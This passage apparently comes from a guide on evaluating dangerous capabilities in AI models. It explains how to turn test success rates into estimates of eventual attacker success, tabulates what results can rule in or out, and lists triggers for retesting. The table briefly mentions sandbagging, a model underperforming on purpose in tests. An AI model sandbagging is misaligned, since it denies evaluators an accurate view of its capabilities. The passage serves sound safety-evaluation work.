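Suppose the developer runs the invented model 200 times and records ten valid successes. The estimated success rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.4% to 9%. The chance of eventual success is then 71% to 99% for the attacker with 50 attempts, 11% to 33% for the attacker on the live network, and 7% to 25% for the person with three laboratory attempts. If the threshold is a 20% chance of eventual success, the model has clearly crossed it for the attacker with 50 attempts, even before the developer adds a margin. The other two ranges include 20%, so the developer has to run more tests or treat the model as having crossed the threshold in those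 cases.

| Result | What it can rule in | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent valid success on first attempts | The capability, even for an actor with one try | Nothing |
| Valid success mainly after retries the actor could make and check | The capability for that actor | Frequent success for someone with one try, if there are enough runs |
| Valid success only with more attempts or help than the actor has | The capability for better-equipped actors | Nothing |
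| No success in a few runs | Nothing | Only a high success rate in that setup |
| No success in enough runs, with sandbagging addressed | Nothing | Eventual success above the chosen level, for that actor and until the margin runs out |

The developer should also decide in advance what would prompt a retest, such as a better scaffold or training method, a fall in prices that gives the actor more attempts, a new option for users to fine-tune the model, or a product that checks and retries work automatically. If a real attack succeeds where the tests failed, the developer should retest immediately. Even if none of these happens, the result should expire at the end of the period the margin was meant to cover. For a model with public weights, the margin has to cover improvements for as long as people are likely to use it.
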